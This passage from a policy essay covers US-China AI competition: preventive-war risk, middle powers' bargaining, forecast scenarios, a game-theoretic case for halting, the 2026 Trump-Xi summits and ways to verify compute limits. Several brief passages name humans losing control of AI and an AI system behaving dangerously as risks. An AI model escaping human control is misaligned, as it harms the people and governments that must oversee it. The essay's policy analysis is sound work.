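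This is also the path on which the preventive-war model predicts the most danger, because power shifts far and fast. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, imagines the United States on course to reach superintelligence three months before China. Beijing would have to accept defeat or do something drastic, such as striking American data centres, unless the two sides made a deal. Delaney points out that the size of the gap matters more than who crosses a line first, because a lead that kept growing could ruin China, while a week's lead would not.

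### What middle powers could do about an American lead

Amadori and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, assume that AI takes over the main steps of AI research and that no agreement stops the race. Under these assumptions, the country with the best AI improves it fastest, so its lead can only grow. They foresee one of three outcomes: one superpower dominates the world, a superpower that is falling behind attacks first, or people lose control of AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes loss of control as the danger least familiar to policymakers. It adds that a state with a decisive advantage could impose a hierarchy on other states, replacing the world without a higher authority that Waltz's theory starts from.

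Amadori and colleagues call a middle power's decision to side with one superpower the "Vassal's Wager". The wager succeeds only if the patron wins the AI race, keeps control of its AI, avoids a great war, and then chooses to respect its ally's sovereignty. If each condition had a 70 per cent chance of being met, given that the earlier ones were met, the wager would succeed 24 per cent of the time. A middle power may still take the wager, because staying neutral would not protect it from most of the same dangers.

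The model gives little weight to chokepoints. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay the superpowers' AI projects, but the researchers expect the superpowers to build their own supply chains within "a handful of years". That estimate looks too short for EUV machines, which would probably take about a decade to replace unless AI greatly speeds up the engineering. The assumption that a lead can only grow is also unproven, since the measured gap between American and Chinese models has not widened.

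A newsletter article from Forethought, a research organisation, suggests how US allies could bargain with Washington. They could support American foreign policy, giving Washington a reason to want them strong, while keeping good enough relations with China to have an alternative. In the extreme, they could threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead of the United States, or demand switches that would let them turn off American data centres. The article describes such threats as far outside normal politics today.

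*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (Amadori et al.) proposes a coalition with trade restrictions and escalating sanctions against any state that pursues dangerous AI research. The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of both world output and world population. The European Union and India would together just pass both thresholds, and ASML would give them a chokepoint in chip production. But the proposal also lets members treat the most dangerous research like an armed attack, which could lead to the war it is meant to prevent.

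### Fast progress that spreads quickly

In *2028* (May 2026), Anthropic expects AI that transforms the economy and the military balance to arrive by 2028. It compares two scenarios with this fast progress. In the first, Washington closes the gaps in its export controls, stops distillation and promotes American AI abroad, and American models lead Chinese ones by 12 to 24 months. In the second, Washington does too little, and Chinese models stay a few months behind. China uses them more widely in its economy and army, and sells cheap, good-enough AI to much of the world.

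At the growth rates used earlier, the best American laboratory would need seven times as much compute as its Chinese competitor for a 12-month lead, and 49 times as much for a 24-month lead. Parrack estimates that it has 3.5 times as much today. Anthropic cites a study in which stricter controls give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's whole AI sector. If the same ratio held between the leading laboratories, the lead would be about 15 months. Stopping distillation could lengthen the lead, but two years looks hard to reach.

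By December 2026, the United States had restricted the renting of chips abroad and American companies were working together against distillation, two of the changes Anthropic wanted. But Moonshot's best model was only about three months behind, so the competition in models still looked more like the second scenario.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends, because stricter controls would weaken Chinese developers that sell similar models at half the price. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* called it "no coincidence" that Anthropic's paper appeared in the same month as Trump's visit to Beijing. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, in Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, was harsher, accusing the company of "unfounded confidence" and of ignoring evidence against its beliefs. Ding's research gives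 him a reason to doubt that the country with the best model wins, though Anthropic accepts that faster adoption could outweigh a lead in intelligence.

Even if capable models spread within months, running them would still take chips, so Taiwan's plants would remain vital to the United States. A halt in production there would remove much of the advantage that American companies expected to gain from new chips. The spread of models would also benefit non-state groups, including criminals. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* advises Washington to prepare for an uncertain spread of AI power among states and non-state groups.

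Beijing would have less reason to attack first. Delaney thinks China is unlikely to lose its place as a great power if its AI stays nearly as good as America's. Washington might feel more threatened than on the first path, because it would be losing a lead it had expected to keep. But a strike on Chinese data centres would do little to stop people around the world from using open-weight models they had already downloaded.

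Middle powers could buy from both sides more easily, since neither could offer much that the other lacked. In Anthropic's second scenario, Huawei and Alibaba use older Chinese chips to build data centres across poorer countries, because China meets its domestic demand with American chips. This scenario depends on Washington loosening its export controls or failing to enforce them.

### Slow progress in which adoption decides

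If the best models stopped improving, Chinese developers would probably match them within a year. Competition would then depend on who could run AI cheaply and put it to use. *The future of AI*, by the European think tank CFG, includes a new "AI winter" among its five scenarios. Progress could also continue while institutions changed slowly, as Kapoor and colleagues expect. Either way, countries would have years to adapt.

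The AI Futures Project agrees that China would be in "a strong position" if AI did not begin to improve itself rapidly until the 2030s. It thinks China could make large numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if American enforcement of export controls stayed mediocre, or in the late 2030s if enforcement improved. Epoch AI's projections for Huawei suggest that China may still trail the United States even if it meets the earlier date. If AI progress is slow, China's stronger advantages are cheap electricity, a huge manufacturing industry and a government that promotes adoption, though it could waste them if few ordinary firms adopt AI.

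Economic strength would matter more than a few months' lead in AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* observes that countries with greater economic and financial resources, or control of a few critical points, have had more power to shape world affairs. Taiwan's chip plants are one of those points, but they would slowly become less important as new plants opened in Arizona and Japan, and as China made more of its own chips. Taiwan would then lose some of whatever protection its chips provide. China would still claim the island, so a war could still begin for reasons that predate AI.

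A state that expects to keep up in AI has little reason to start a preventive war over it. But Amadori and colleagues warn that even if progress plateaued, weaker AI could produce weapons that undermine nuclear deterrence, persuade people on a massive scale, or concentrate wealth and power by putting many people out of work. Middle powers would have time to build data centres and adapt open-weight models, but even without a superintelligence, they would lose bargaining power if American or Chinese companies automated large parts of their economies.

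### Why rivals might agree to limits

An enforced limit means giving up a chance of winning in return for avoiding a disaster. Suppose that winning the race is worth 1 to a state, a reliable halt is worth 0.5, and losing the race or losing control of AI is worth nothing. The state prefers a halt if:

0.5 > (1 − chance of losing control) × chance of winning

A state with a 20 per cent chance of winning the AI race prefers a halt whatever the risk of losing control of AI. A state with an 80 per cent chance prefers a halt only if it puts that risk at 38 per cent or more. If its chance of winning falls to 60 per cent, a 17 per cent risk is enough. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue, similarly, that a moratorium on superintelligence serves a state's own interests under some conditions.

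Anthropic argues that safety talks with China go best when the United States has a large lead. The example only partly supports this, because a large lead makes the follower keener to agree but the leader less willing. If Washington is the side that needs persuading, a narrow gap may make an agreement more likely.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the US–China contest over superintelligence a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does but will race if it expects the other to cheat. They argue that anyone who believes superintelligence would be militarily decisive should also expect a race to bring great-power conflict, loss of control over AI and damage to democracy. If this is a trust dilemma, better ways to check compliance could lead a state to hold back even if its goals stayed the same.

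The AI Futures Project turned this idea into a detailed proposal, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. The proposal is a recommendation, not a forecast, and has the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Alexander, who wrote parts of it, sets out the main steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Under the plan, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that both can inspect. They then raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities, pause in the mid-2030s when AI matches the most brilliant people, and use those systems to work out how to make stronger ones safe.

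The plan also tries to limit what either side could gain by withdrawing. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, each country could hold switches to disable the other's new data centres. Alternatively, each could build its new centres where the other could destroy them without attacking its territory, with American centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Few governments would accept either arrangement today.

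Taiwan would make joint control of new chips seriously difficult, because Chinese and American inspectors would have to examine TSMC's output. Taiwan's government would have to agree, and Beijing does not recognise that government's authority to do so. Beijing would probably object if Taiwan signed as an equal, but many Taiwanese would see a deal between Washington and Beijing alone as a step towards Chinese control. Alexander's account omits this problem and describes the places that make the chips as the United States, China and "client states".

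Plan A offers other countries data centres, access to the resulting AI and a share of the wealth, but little say in decisions. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), also begins with an executive council made up of the United States and China. The council could later admit states with particular leverage over AI, so the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have a reason to protect their chokepoints.

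### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

The two governments have begun to talk about AI risks but have not announced any limits on AI development.

| Meeting | Main results | Unresolved or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Trade and investment agreements | The American fact sheet does not mention Taiwan |
| Washington, September | AI dialogue, channel for AI incidents, faster work on military crisis communications | Taiwan and technology competition |
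| Shenzhen, November | Spoken support for AI guardrails and human control | No new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology |

The September summit went furthest, with an agreement to set up a channel for officials to warn each other when an AI system behaves dangerously. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes the plan as a way of handling "AI-related incidents". The channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, provided that officials answer it. The talks brought no major breakthrough, but analysts told CBS News that the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reported that a joint Board of Trade had started work that week. By contrast, The Federal's *White House fact sheet on Trump's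 China visit highlights trade deals* noted that the official American summary of the May talks left out Taiwan, which had reportedly featured prominently in private.

The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November was friendly. Ng reports that Trump praised a "very special relationship" and that Xi spoke of the need to "manage differences". Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" for AI but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. In November 2024, the White House's written record of a meeting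 between Biden and Xi included a statement that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise Bessent described is broader, but because it is unwritten, either side could later deny it or define it narrowly.

The trade truce gives these talks some stability. The two countries agreed to it after Trump and Xi met in South Korea in 2025, and it was originally set to run until 10 November 2026 (Fox Business, *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*). At the September summit, they extended it to 10 January 2027 (Open Magazine, *US-China Extend Trade Truce*, 2026). China put its side of the extension into effect on 9 November (AsiaOne, *China extends US trade truce by 2 months*, 2026).

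Two months is a short time to negotiate anything about AI. Before the meeting, Ganglani (2026), in *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*, listed the truce deadline and new export controls among the main issues. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reported that both were still unresolved afterwards. The American rule on renting chips took effect on the day the leaders met. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) named the new chip restrictions, the unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington as threats to the thaw.

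On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. He cannot make the United States or China join. A UN process could give smaller countries a voice and help countries agree on common definitions, but any limit on frontier AI would depend mainly on those two governments.

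### How inspectors could check limits on compute

Compute is easier to monitor than data or algorithms. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, argues that frontier models need huge amounts of compute and that the data centres providing it are large and easy to detect. According to the brief, the compute these models need has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Inspectors would still have to confirm that declared data centres were doing what their owners said and that nobody had hidden others.

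Inspectors would start by counting chips. Few plants make them, so inspectors could compare production records with sales records, deliveries of high-bandwidth memory and the serial numbers in each data centre. Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project expects inspectors to find 98.5 per cent of existing chips this way. If China had 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, the missing 1.5 per cent would be 75,000, nearly the capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger. But outside estimates are far less precise, and Epoch AI's highest figure for smuggled chips is more than a million above its lowest. Inspectors could therefore miss several hundred thousand chips unless Beijing helped to trace them.

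A chip could also prove roughly where it is. A trusted computer sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it, and the computer times the reply:

greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai could not pass for one in Singapore, about 3,800 kilometres away, because its reply would take at least 38 milliseconds. Delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. If engineers extracted the chip's key, another device near the trusted computer could answer in its place. Older chips without this feature would need physical checks.

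Inspectors would need to know what a chip is doing as well as where it is. They could ask a developer to record its training runs, then repeat random parts on a trusted machine and compare the results. They could also monitor a site's electricity use and restrict the connections between its chips, since training a large model requires far more data traffic between chips than most other work. Each method has to protect trade secrets, or neither government would let the other's inspectors in. Alexander expects the equipment to take one or two years to develop. Kokotajlo puts its initial cost at a few billion dollars, plus 0.1 to 1 per cent of the cost of each new data centre.

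*An international AI slowdown is ready* argues that governments could act now by placing human inspectors inside every major laboratory to watch the staff, computers and research. This "Whole-Lab Inspection" would require little new technology, but it would give a rival's inspectors an excellent chance to learn the laboratory's methods, and it could not find undeclared laboratories.

Better training methods would gradually weaken any fixed limit on compute. MIRI's draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and put any group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents under monitoring. Sixteen H100s working at 40 per cent of their rated 16-bit speed would need about five years to perform that many operations. But if the compute required kept halving every eight months, the same result would take a sixteenth as many operations after 32 months, and the 16 chips could finish in less than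 four months. The draft therefore restricts some research as well as training. Research is much harder to monitor, because a few people can do it with ordinary computers.

No pair of rival states has tested such a system on AI. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, notes that many essential parts do not exist yet, according to Plan A's own assessment. He also rejects the claim that the system would work without trust, since each side would have to trust the initial declarations, the monitoring devices, the inspectors and whoever settled disputes. Above all, monitoring can reveal a violation but cannot give a state a reason to stay in an agreement once its interests change. The United States and Russia had decades of practice counting each other's nuclear weapons when Russia suspended the New START treaty in 2023, during the war in Ukraine. The treaty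 expired in 2026.
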